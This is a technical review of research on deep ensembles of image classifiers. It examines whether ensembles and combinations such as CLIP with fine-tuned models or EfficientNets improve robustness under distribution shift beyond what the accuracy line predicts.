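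The real ensembles behaved much like this. Abe and colleagues tested five-member ensembles of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. For WideResNet-28-10 on CINIC-10 and AlexNet on ImageNetV2, the variance was clearly higher on the shifted images, but the curves differed by only about 1%. Elsewhere the difference was usually a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. Scattered exceptions, such as DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest noise, followed no pattern across networks or types of shift.

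The arithmetic did not guarantee this result. Diversity can be high while member uncertainty is low. For example, two members that are each certain of a different class have no uncertainty of their own but a variance of 0.5. Abe and colleagues applied the same analysis to a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an exact formula for its uncertainty. They fitted it to 25 points in one half of a range, and its equivalent of diversity was much higher in the empty half, even at equal levels of noise. The method can therefore detect such an effect. But ImageNetV2 and CINIC-10 contain photographs of familiar classes and are much closer to the training data than the empty half was to the 25 points, so diversity could still be informative about images less like the training data.

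Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used mutual information, a measure of how much an ensemble's members disagree, to detect images from outside the training distribution at ImageNet scale. On some datasets this gave a false positive rate 30–40% worse than a single network's entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. Ensembles were still better detectors than single networks overall. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the ordinary benefit of averaging several classifiers, since detection is itself a classification task with two classes.

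### Gains on the same images

The variance of the members' predictions also equals the amount by which averaging improves on the average member's Brier score. The curves therefore imply that averaging helps about as much on an ordinary image as on a shifted one, if the members are equally uncertain about both. Abe and colleagues next asked whether averaging and enlarging the network help on the same images.

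One study improved on a single ResNet-18 in two ways, by combining four ResNet-18s and by training one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. It measured each method's gain on an image as the drop in Brier score from the single ResNet-18. The ensemble and the wide network had the same overall Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Across images, their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the images that benefited from one method mostly benefited from the other.

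The correlation is high partly because both gains are measured from the same ResNet-18's losses. Any other model has more room to improve on an image that this network happens to get badly wrong. Even if the three models' losses were unrelated and equally variable, the two gains would have a correlation of 0.5.

Abe and colleagues dealt with this by adding controls. They replaced the ensemble with a second single network to see how similar the gains of two single networks are, and replaced the wide network with a second ensemble to make the same comparison between ensembles. If ensembles improved predictions in a distinctive way, the gains of an ensemble and a single network should be less similar than those of two models of the same kind. They repeated the comparison with an ensemble of VGG-11s, an older design, using CINIC-10 as the shifted set.

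| Model | Role | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shifted set: CIFAR-10.1* | | | |
| ResNet-18 ensemble | Main pair | 94.26% | 86.10% |
| WideResNet-18-4 | Main pair | 94.28% | 86.26% |
| WideResNet-18 | Control, single | 92.77% | 84.61% |
| VGG-11 ensemble | Control, ensemble | 93.72% | 84.12% |
| *Shifted set: CINIC-10* | | | |
| VGG-11 ensemble | Main pair | 93.44% | 67.88% |
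| WideResNet-18-4 | Main pair | 94.32% | 68.84% |
| WideResNet-18-2 | Control, single | 93.93% | 68.59% |
| GoogleNet ensemble | Control, ensemble | 93.68% | 69.10% |

A statistical test of whether two sets of points come from the same distribution found no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons. The comparisons covered both pairs, ordinary and shifted images, two loss functions and both kinds of control.

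This supports the claim that the two methods improve predictions on similar images, but it does not prove that they are equivalent. The test could have missed a moderate difference because it used a general threshold that depends on the number of images, and such thresholds are lenient. On CIFAR-10.1, which has about 2,000 images, the statistic had to exceed 0.15 to count as significant, and the largest observed value was 0.008. The controls for CIFAR-10.1 were also 1.5 to 2.1 points less accurate on the shifted images than the models they stood in for.

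All the ensembles in this test were homogeneous, so it doesn't show whether a larger network would also reproduce the gains from combining different kinds of models, such as a ResNet-50 and an image-text model. Abe and colleagues also matched models by performance, so the test doesn't establish whether a single network can match an ensemble that uses the same amount of compute.

### Ensembles on the accuracy line

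The most direct test of robustness was whether ensembles do better under shift than the accuracy line of single networks predicts.

Abe and colleagues plotted error on ordinary images against error on shifted ones for many single networks and ensembles. For ImageNet, they used 78 networks from Taori and colleagues and 15 others. For CIFAR-10, they used 137 networks, covering 32 architectures, from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The table shows how closely a straight line fits each group. R² is the share of the variation in performance on shifted images that the line explains, so 1 is a perfect fit.

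| Measure | ImageNetV2, single networks | ImageNetV2, ensembles | CINIC-10, single networks | CINIC-10, ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.883 | 0.848 |
| Log loss | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.864 | 0.896 |
| Brier score | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.890 | 0.873 |
| Calibration error (squared version) | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.632 | 0.801 |

On ImageNetV2, a single line through all 367 single networks and ensembles also has an R² of 0.995 for error, so the two groups follow the same line, which good separate fits alone would not show. The results for log loss and the Brier score were similar, although the trend for log loss was less straight. These two measures matter because many of the earlier claims for ensembles were about the quality of their probabilities rather than their top answers.

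The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker. When Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines for error on CINIC-10, the coefficient was 0.029 for single networks and 0.039 for ensembles. They say the coefficients differ by at most 1%, which is true of the absolute difference (0.01), but the relative difference is about a third. Given the standard errors, chance could explain the gap. Their published table repeats the CINIC-10 figures exactly for CIFAR-10.1, apparently by mistake, so the plot is the only evidence for that dataset.

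Most models trained on the same images end up on the line, whatever their design. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, after rescaling the axes. On several CIFAR-10 shifts, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare a new image with stored examples, followed the same trend as deep networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line and rarely off it. It would therefore have been surprising if an average of such models had left the line, especially on ImageNetV2, where individual models follow it so closely.

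Models differ far more under some shifts. Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. This scatter leaves no useful line to compare an ensemble with, yet the choice of model matters a great deal. Abe and colleagues did not test ensembles on this kind of shift. Their closest test was severe image corruption, where single networks also strayed from the line, but ensembles and single networks still overlapped heavily.

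### The exception for calibration

The case is weakest for calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, shows no clear trend between ordinary and shifted images, so there is no expected level to compare an ensemble against. Abe and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a version that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root.

With this squared version, there was a trend on CINIC-10, and ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary images. On ImageNetV2, the networks split into two groups by architecture, and a single line explained only about 11% of the variation, which is too little to show whether ensembles do better than expected.

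By the usual measure of calibration, ensembles showed some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, but on the other two pairs of test sets most ensembles overlapped with single networks. The advantage on CIFAR-10.1 may not be real, because the test set is small, which makes calibration estimates noisy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the finding about accuracy also holds for calibration, which affects how well an ensemble resolves its members' disagreements.

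### Ensembles of different architectures

Members that differ only in random seed share many errors, so one might expect a more varied ensemble to rise above the line. To test this, Abe and colleagues sorted the 137 CIFAR-10 networks and the 78 ImageNet networks into bins by accuracy on ordinary images, then built each heterogeneous ensemble from four networks drawn at random from one bin. The members therefore had similar accuracy but could differ in architecture and training settings.

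These heterogeneous ensembles also fell on the line. Abe and colleagues plot them but report no separate R² for them, though most of the ensembles in the ImageNetV2 fit were heterogeneous. Only three ImageNet architectures were trained with several seeds, and each had five homogeneous ensembles, so about 259 of the 274 ensembles in that fit must have been heterogeneous. Single models that imitate an ensemble, for instance by switching off random units at each prediction, were on the line too.

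How far this result applies to differently trained models depends on the members' training data. The 78 ImageNet networks were the standard models of Taori and colleagues, so they were all trained only on ImageNet, although their designs ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Taori and colleagues put 30 networks trained on much more data, such as a billion Instagram photographs or Google's JFT collection, in a separate group.

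That other group contained most of the accurate networks with notable effective robustness. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on the Instagram photographs were 1.5 points above. But a ResNet-101 trained on JFT was 0.2 points below, so more data did not always help. Abe and colleagues used only the standard group for ImageNet, so they left out the difference in training most likely to produce an ensemble above the line.

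Their result is therefore compatible with that of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, whose largest gains came from image-text models. Those gains were on ordinary images, and an ensemble can improve on ordinary images without leaving the line.

The random draws are also limited because they show only how a typical mixture of ImageNet networks behaves. Someone building an ensemble would choose members that complement each other, as Wenzel et al. and Zaidi et al. did, and such an ensemble might behave differently.

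### What Abe and colleagues concede

Abe and colleagues dispute the belief that an ensemble offers protection against shift that a sufficiently good single network would lack, but they do not advise against ensembles. They agree that an ensemble has a lower loss than its average member, on both ordinary and shifted images, and that diversity produces this improvement. They also regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and acknowledge that a single network that performs as well can be hard to train.

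This concession matters most for the best networks available. The accuracy line can predict how a better single network would perform under shift, but someone still has to find a design and training recipe that reaches the required accuracy. Combining existing networks avoids that search but requires running several of them for every image.

Abe and colleagues also limit their conclusions to large networks that can fit their training data almost perfectly. They expect that ensembles of weaker models, such as small decision trees, may behave differently. The same group examined the role of diversity again in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023).

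The choice of test sets is a more serious limit. The ImageNet experiments covered only ImageNetV2, which is among the mildest natural shifts, and the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C. They did not include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet. The method would have worked on ObjectNet, where Taori and colleagues found standard single networks follow a line with an R² of 0.95.

### Deep ensembles in later research

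Many researchers still treat deep ensembles as the benchmark for other methods. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, call them the gold standard for accuracy and calibration, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) repeats that ensembles are robust to distribution shift. These claims conflict with Abe and colleagues' findings only if they mean that an ensemble is more robust than an equally accurate single network.

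Newer experiments do not always compare an ensemble with a larger network that matches it on ordinary images. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that ensembles of ResNet-18s were more accurate and better calibrated than one ResNet-18 on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%. Abe and colleagues would expect the same result. It could count against them only if the ensemble also beat such a larger network, but every model in the comparison used the ResNet-18 architecture.

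The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but says their advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. It cites Abe and colleagues as finding that much of an ensemble's benefit can be had with less computation. This goes beyond their evidence, because they matched single networks to ensembles by performance and did not show that the single networks needed less computation.

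Abe and colleagues trained most of their homogeneous ensembles from scratch, but practitioners often download one large pretrained network and fine-tune it for their task, which creates another difficulty for homogeneous ensembles. According to *Asymmetric Duos*, members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to be too similar for averaging to help much, and pretraining several large networks is often too expensive. Combining networks that different developers have already pretrained is a cheaper way to get variety, and the resulting ensemble is usually heterogeneous.

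## The case for combining models that rely on different cues

Abe and colleagues left out the networks with the highest effective robustness, so their result does not rule out a more deliberate way of building an ensemble. A third view is that the benefit depends on which features of a photograph each member uses. A network trained on ImageNet may use the grass behind a cow as well as the cow's shape. If another member relies on shape alone, or on some other incidental cue, different photographs will mislead the two. People usually apply this idea by pairing a model that is accurate on familiar images with one that loses less accuracy under distribution shift.

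### Calibrated ensembles

Methods that make a classifier more robust often make it less accurate on familiar images. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, tried to avoid this trade-off by keeping both the ordinary classifier, which they call the standard model, and the robust one. Their method has three steps:

1. Set aside some labelled in-distribution images for validation.
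2. Calibrate each model with the temperature at which its average confidence on these images equals its accuracy.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities and choose the class with the highest average.

The method needs no images from the shifted set. Kumar and colleagues took their pairs of standard and robust models from earlier work on robustness. For ImageNet, the robust model was zero-shot CLIP and the standard model was a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. For four other shifts, both models started from the same pretrained network, but every layer of the standard model was retrained and only the last layer of the robust one. The eleven natural shifts included satellite data from new regions, new species of familiar animals, and faces with hats.

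| Average accuracy | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble matched or beat the better member on ten of the eleven shifts. Calibration contributed to this, raising accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7% over these shifts and three harder ones. Choosing the members' weights to maximise in-distribution accuracy did worse, at 72.1%, because this gives more weight to the standard model. On ImageNet-R, ensembles weighted this way scored below 65%, while zero-shot CLIP alone scored 77.5%.

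Both models became less well calibrated under shift. The standard model's expected calibration error rose from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the robust model's from 2.3% to 6.8%. When land-cover classifiers trained on other regions were tested on Africa, the robust model was about 5 points more accurate than the standard one but 6 points less confident. The ensemble still scored 60.8%, slightly more than the robust model's 60.4%. Averaging can evidently work even when the less accurate model is more confident overall, as long as confidence is informative enough on individual images.

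### A cue that weakens and a cue that reverses

An invented example shows when the method works. Suppose two models must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The robust model uses the bird's shape. In half the photographs the shape is clear, and the model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. In the other half the shape is unclear, and the model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The standard model uses the background. It is always 80% confident and is right on 80% of familiar photographs.

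Because the more confident member prevails when the two disagree, shape decides the clear photographs and background decides the rest:

ensemble accuracy = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × accuracy of the background cue

The next table applies this rule to several kinds of shift, assuming shape remains as reliable as before. The formula does not apply to the third row, because there the standard model has no preference and the ensemble always follows shape.

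| Background in the new photographs | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Less reliable | 65% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Absent, standard model undecided | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Random, standard model still 80% confident | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Reversed | 20% | 75% | 55% |

The ensemble beats both members when the background is less reliable but still informative. It falls 20 points below the robust model when the background cue reverses, with most waterbirds on land and most landbirds on water. Poor calibration would also remove the ensemble's advantage. If the standard model were 95% confident instead of 80%, the ensemble would follow it in every disagreement and do no better than the standard model alone.

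Kumar and colleagues prove similar results for a more general stylised model. They assume that the two models' outputs are statistically independent among images of any one class. If both models are also calibrated and the classes are equally common, adding their logits is the best way to combine them on familiar data. Under shift, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either member if the standard model's cues are missing or if both models' cues weaken equally. If the standard model's cues reverse, the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of its members.

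A cue counts as missing only if the standard model becomes undecided. In the fourth row of the table, the background carries no information but the standard model remains confident, and the ensemble does worse than the robust model. Networks are often overconfident under distribution shift, so a cue can harm the ensemble even if it does not reverse.

The three harder shifts tested reversed cues directly. They were two text datasets and Waterbirds, a set of artificially composed images in which the usual link between bird and background does not hold. Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of class and cue a model handled worst. On Waterbirds, the standard model scored 60.4% and the robust one 88.1%. Across the three datasets, the ensembles scored about 75%, compared with 61% for the standard models and 83% for the robust ones, as calculated from the published averages.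 The robust model alone is therefore the better choice when reversed cues are expected.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ensemble of two networks normally has to run both on every image. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, avoided this cost by averaging the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They began with a zero-shot model such as CLIP and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, which raises accuracy there but usually costs effective robustness. They then combined the two versions, weight by weight:

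new weights = (1 − α) × zero-shot weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. Wortsman and colleagues call the method WiSE-FT and recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. They also averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two separately trained networks, EfficientNet-B6 and the larger EfficientNet-L2. The table gives results with equal weights for the largest CLIP model they used.

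| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 68.5% | 77.6% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86.5% | 77.7% | 65.6% | 47.8% | 58.3% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
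| CLIP + B6, outputs averaged | 86.2% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 63.8% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 80.8% | 74.6% | 47.6% | 69.8% | 84.7% | 71.5% |
| CLIP + L2, outputs averaged | 87.4% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 63.4% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 78.8% |

WiSE-FT beat both original models on ImageNet and on all five shifts. Wortsman and colleagues report a gain of 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods under shift. But with BASIC-L, a more accurate image-text model, equal weights gave 83.4% accuracy under shift, below the zero-shot model's 84.1%. A smaller α would have avoided the loss, but finding the best value requires labelled images from the shifted set.

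The pairs with EfficientNets matter more for the general argument because their members differ in architecture, objective and data. They also show how accurate such ensembles are on natural shifts, which Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not report. CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 together scored 78.8% on average, 5.5 points more than the better model alone.

Averaging weights would not have worked for those pairs. The two networks must have the same architecture, so that their weights correspond one to one, and a shared starting point. Networks with the same architecture but different random starts can store the same knowledge in different places, so weights in the same position have no particular relation to each other. Averaging two such networks produces one that does no better than chance. A fine-tuned network usually stays close enough to its pretrained original that accuracy remains high at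 every mixture of the two, though Wortsman and colleagues consider the exact reason an open problem.

If fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, averaging weights is equivalent to averaging logits. The averaged model scored 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% on shifted images, where zero-shot CLIP scored 73.4% and the fitted classifier 72.6%. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the two methods differ. Wortsman and colleagues found that both improved the trade-off between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones, but averaging logits took twice the computation.

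They used the linear version to examine why the combination works. They measured a model's confidence as the gap between its highest and second-highest logits. The fitted classifier was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was more confident under shift. When the two models disagreed and the ensemble's prediction matched one of theirs, it matched the zero-shot model's more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. The ensemble thus relied more on each model where that model was stronger, without any information about which set an image came from.

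### Members with different spurious cues

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that averaging can help even when no member is especially robust and every member relies on spurious features, which predict the class in training but not reliably elsewhere. The two methods above leave this case unexplained.

Suppose that in the training photographs camels are brown and stand on sand, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. One member of the ensemble uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first scores cow at 0.6 and dog at 0.4, while the second scores camel at 0.6 and dog at 0.4. Averaging the scores gives dog 0.4 and cow and camel 0.3 each, so the ensemble is right even though both members are wrong, as in the earlier husky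 example. This happens because shape supports the correct answer in both members, while their spurious features support different wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a model with three classes in which every feature effectively casts one vote. Reliable features always vote for the true class. Under shift, each spurious feature has a probability p of voting for a class drawn at random, so it votes for any particular wrong class with probability p/3. Take a member with two reliable features and three spurious ones. It fails if all three spurious votes go to the same wrong class, which has probability 2(p/3)³. The true class ties for first place if two spurious votes go to one wrong class and the third goes to the other, which has probability 6(p/3)³. Counting half the ties as errors gives

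error of one member = 2(p/3)³ + 3(p/3)³ = 5p³/27

An ensemble of two such members with no features in common has four reliable votes and six spurious ones. At least four of the six must go to the same wrong class before it can fail, and the same kind of count gives

error of the ensemble = 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729

At p = 0.9, the error falls from 13.5% to 2.7%. The paper's formula for a single member, p³/9, gives 8.1%, but its simulation gives 13.4%, which agrees with the count above.

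The result depends on the spurious features failing independently. If a change of scene alters them all at once, or if they reverse, the wrong votes will go to the same class. A member with no reliable features can also make the ensemble perform worse than its partner would alone.

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues made images of digits with 32 coloured patches, and in training the colour of each patch matched the digit perfectly. They trained small networks that differed only in random seed. When each patch had an 80% chance of taking a random colour, two networks scored 48.6% and 49.3%, their ensemble scored 55.3%, and an ensemble of sixteen scored 64.9%. Different seeds were enough to produce this gain because each network had learned a different subset of the patches. In a second version, all 32 patches had the same colour, which left only one spurious feature to learn, and combining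 even sixteen networks brought no improvement.

The evidence from photographs is less direct. Lin and colleagues tested WiSE-FT on the five ImageNet shifts and counted the images that the averaged network got right although both originals got them wrong. To allow for chance effects of averaging weights, they subtracted the images that only the averaged network got wrong, about 0.5% of every set. The remaining corrections made up a substantial part of the improvement under shift, and on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A they exceeded the whole gain over the better original. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had found such corrections on well under 1% of ordinary photographs.

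These counts fit the theory but do not show that different spurious features caused the rescues. Lin and colleagues support that explanation with heat maps of the image regions that influenced each network, which suggest that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models used different features. Averaging weights also produces a new network, which may be right for reasons unrelated to either original model.

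Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was badly overconfident under shift. On ImageNet-A, its average confidence was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%. This does not necessarily contradict Wortsman and colleagues' finding that the zero-shot model is the more confident one under shift, because a fine-tuned model can be less confident than the zero-shot model and still be far too confident. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two models' logits, using a version with only the last layer fine-tuned, while Lin and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy after fine-tuning every layer.

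To reduce the overconfidence, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with softened labels and blended images before averaging the weights. Average accuracy on the five shifted sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet. Part of the gain may come from a better fine-tuned model, since its own accuracy under shift rose from 53.8% to 56.6%. But giving the original fine-tuned weights less influence also raised average accuracy, to 64.1%, although this required choosing the best mixture for each shifted set.

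### Inherited and added robustness

An ensemble that includes CLIP can lie above the accuracy line simply because CLIP does. Combining models adds effective robustness only if the ensemble lies further above the line than its members' own robustness would explain. One reasonable benchmark is picking one member at random for each image. Where the accuracy line is straight, this procedure's effective robustness is exactly the average of the members' values.

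ImageNetV2 allows a rough test, using the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to relate ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.6% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 64.8% on ImageNetV2. It scored 70.5%, which is 5.7 points above the line. The table repeats this calculation for the equal-weight combinations that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

| Combined with zero-shot CLIP | Partner's effective robustness | Average with CLIP's 5.7 | Ensemble's effective robustness |
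|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a fitted classifier | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (WiSE-FT) | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

None of the four ensembles visibly exceeds the average of its members, and all are well below CLIP. On this test, averaging improved accuracy on both sets of photographs by about as much as the accuracy line predicts, and the rest of the ensembles' robustness came from their members. The line may be too shallow for models this accurate, but a steeper one would lower the ensembles' values further.

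ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and on the other test sets the ensemble's accuracy relates differently to that of its members. On ImageNet-R, EfficientNet-B6 scored 65.6%, CLIP 89.0%, and their ensemble 89.2%. Choosing between the two models' predictions at random would have scored about 77%. The ensemble roughly matched CLIP instead, probably because CLIP was the more confident member on renditions. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ensemble beat CLIP by 2.9 points. These gains are useful to anyone who needs one system for both ordinary photographs and images like these. But the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 9.6 points higher than CLIP's, so a gain of 0.2 or 2.9 points under shift is not evidence that its effective robustness is greater than CLIP's.

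Kumar and colleagues provide another check, because on six of their datasets they also combined two standard models and two robust ones.

| Accuracy under shift | Two standard models | Two robust models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subtypes of familiar categories (Entity-30) | 61.7% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Sketches to photographs (DomainNet) | 57.9% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 to a similar dataset (STL-10) | 83.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
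| New animal species (Living-17) | 78.6% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Land cover in Africa | 57.5% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Faces with hats (CelebA) | 73.7% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| Average | 68.8% | 76.2% | 76.5% |

Under shift, the mixed pairs averaged only 0.3 points higher than the robust pairs and were behind on three of the six datasets, which suggests that different cues were not the main source of robustness. The mixed pairs had a larger advantage on familiar data, averaging 91.8% compared with 89.7% for the robust pairs. The standard member therefore mainly restored accuracy on familiar images, while the robust member provided most of the robustness. The result on STL-10 is the clearest exception to this pattern.

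Combining networks added robustness in the experiment on digits with coloured patches. When the shift was very slight, each network was already right on practically every image, so the ensemble had no room to improve on familiar data, but it gained several points under a larger shift. Abe and colleagues found nothing similar among networks trained only on ImageNet. Perhaps those networks mostly rely on the same spurious features, as the digit networks had to when all 32 patches shared one colour, or perhaps the features of real photographs tend to fail together.

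Differences in pretraining data may add a little. Wortsman and colleagues cite a comparison by Mustafa and colleagues, in which an ensemble of networks pretrained on different datasets beat a similar-sized ensemble trained on one dataset by 0.8 to 1.6 points under natural shift. That gain could reflect higher overall accuracy. A cleaner test would combine two equally robust models trained on different datasets, such as CLIP and ALIGN, and measure whether the pair lies further above the line than either model alone.

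## Which differences in training make errors differ: architecture, objective or data

Neither study shows whether the training differences that make models' errors differ most can also lift an ensemble above the accuracy line. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who varied the training data widely, tested no shifted images, and the ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested on shifted images combined only models trained on the same data. Models with similar errors do tend to fall on the same line, however, and a model whose errors are unlike the others' has a better chance of leaving it. An ensemble that contains such a model might also have a better chance.

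### Why models with similar errors share an accuracy line

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the errors of 66 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to DenseNet and Inception. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of images and all were wrong on 4.7%. Similarity was also high among 20 randomly chosen designs from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10, which had an average accuracy of 96.8%. On average, two of these were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 93.8% for independent errors.

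In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) used this similarity to explain the accuracy line. Their argument depends on the dominance probability of two models, which is the probability that the less accurate model classifies an image correctly and the more accurate one does not. If it is zero, the more accurate model is right on every image that the less accurate one classifies correctly.

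If three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and every dominance probability is zero, then all three are right on 60% of the images, only the two better models are right on another 10%, and only the best model is right on a further 10%. When the models are tested on new photographs, the middle model's accuracy stays exactly halfway between the other two if the two 10% groups grow or shrink equally. It departs from the line between them only if the groups change by different amounts.

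A large enough shift could change them very differently. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, the two groups go from 10% each to 40% and 0%, and the three accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%. The argument therefore also requires the two sets of photographs to be close. For each combination of right and wrong answers from three models, let p be its share of the original images and q its share of the new ones. The sets are close if

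(1 − δ₁) × p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂) × p + ν₂

for small values of the four constants. Images that all three models get right, or all get wrong, don't matter here, because a change in their number moves all three accuracies equally. Mania and Sra checked the remaining 274,560 combinations for the 66 models. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the condition held with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

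With these constants, a 10% group can shrink to 6.4% or grow to 14.6%. If one group did the first and the other did the second, the middle model would be 4.1 points from the halfway mark. The general bound, for models with accuracies a ≤ b ≤ c and dominance probabilities of zero, is

distance from the line ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂) × (b − a) × (c − b) / (c − a) + a small term in ν₁ and ν₂

where the line runs through the weakest and the strongest model. In the example the bound is 5.5 points. The small term allows for new images on which a weaker model is right and a better one wrong.

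If the three models err independently, the same degree of closeness guarantees much less. Mania and Sra constructed this case:

| Models that are right | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 60% model | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Only the 70% model | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Only the 80% model | 9.6% | 14.0% |
| The 60% and 70% models | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| The 60% and 80% models | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| The 70% and 80% models | 22.4% | 15.0% |
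| All three | 33.6% | 33.6% |

Every change is within the limits, but all the groups that depend on the 70% model shrink while the others grow. The accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line.

The dominance probabilities in this example are between 0.12 and 0.18. Among the 66 real ImageNet models, every dominance probability was under 0.09 and 76% were under 0.05. If Mania and Sra allowed values up to 0.05, the middle model could be at most 8.4 points from the line, or 4.5 points with tighter constants that 95% of the combinations satisfy. With the axes rescaled, none of the 66 real models was more than about one point from the fitted trend. Similarity and closeness are therefore enough to produce a rough line, but they do not fully explain how tight it is.

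In this argument, an ensemble counts as one more model. Two ResNet-50s that differ only in seed have an error inconsistency of 8.5%, meaning that exactly one of them is right on 8.5% of images. Their ensemble gets about 40% of those images wrong, or about 3.4% of all images, so each member is right where the ensemble is wrong on only about 1.7%. This very low dominance probability helps explain why Abe and colleagues found homogeneous ensembles on the line.

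### How far image-text models depart from the pattern

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues published error inconsistencies rather than dominance probabilities, but one follows from the other. Call the dominance probability d. Only the weaker model is right on a share d of the images. Only the stronger one is right on a share that is larger by exactly the difference in their accuracies. Adding the two shares gives

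error inconsistency = accuracy gap + 2 × dominance probability

For ResNet-50 (76.2%) and zero-shot ALIGN (75.5%), the inconsistency is 22.95%, so

dominance probability = (0.2295 − 0.007) / 2 ≈ 0.11

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues do not report this value, which was calculated from the published figures. It is higher than the value for any pair among the 66 ImageNet models. The difference is even larger for partners of similar accuracy trained only on ImageNet, for which the same calculation gives 0.04 to 0.07.

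Dominance probabilities are hard to compare when accuracies differ, because a very accurate model makes few errors and so leaves few images that only the weaker model can get right. Dividing by the value expected if errors were independent corrects for this. That value is the weaker model's accuracy times the stronger model's error rate, or 0.18 for ResNet-50 and ALIGN. The result, here called the independence ratio, is 0% when the stronger model is right on every image the weaker one gets right, and 100% when their errors are independent. It is 62% for ResNet-50 and ALIGN, and 23% for two ResNet-50s trained with different seeds.

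When Mania and Sra revised their paper, CLIP had just appeared and was the only model they knew of with improved robustness on ImageNetV2. They guessed that it departed from the linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy because its errors were unlike those of earlier models, but they did not test this.

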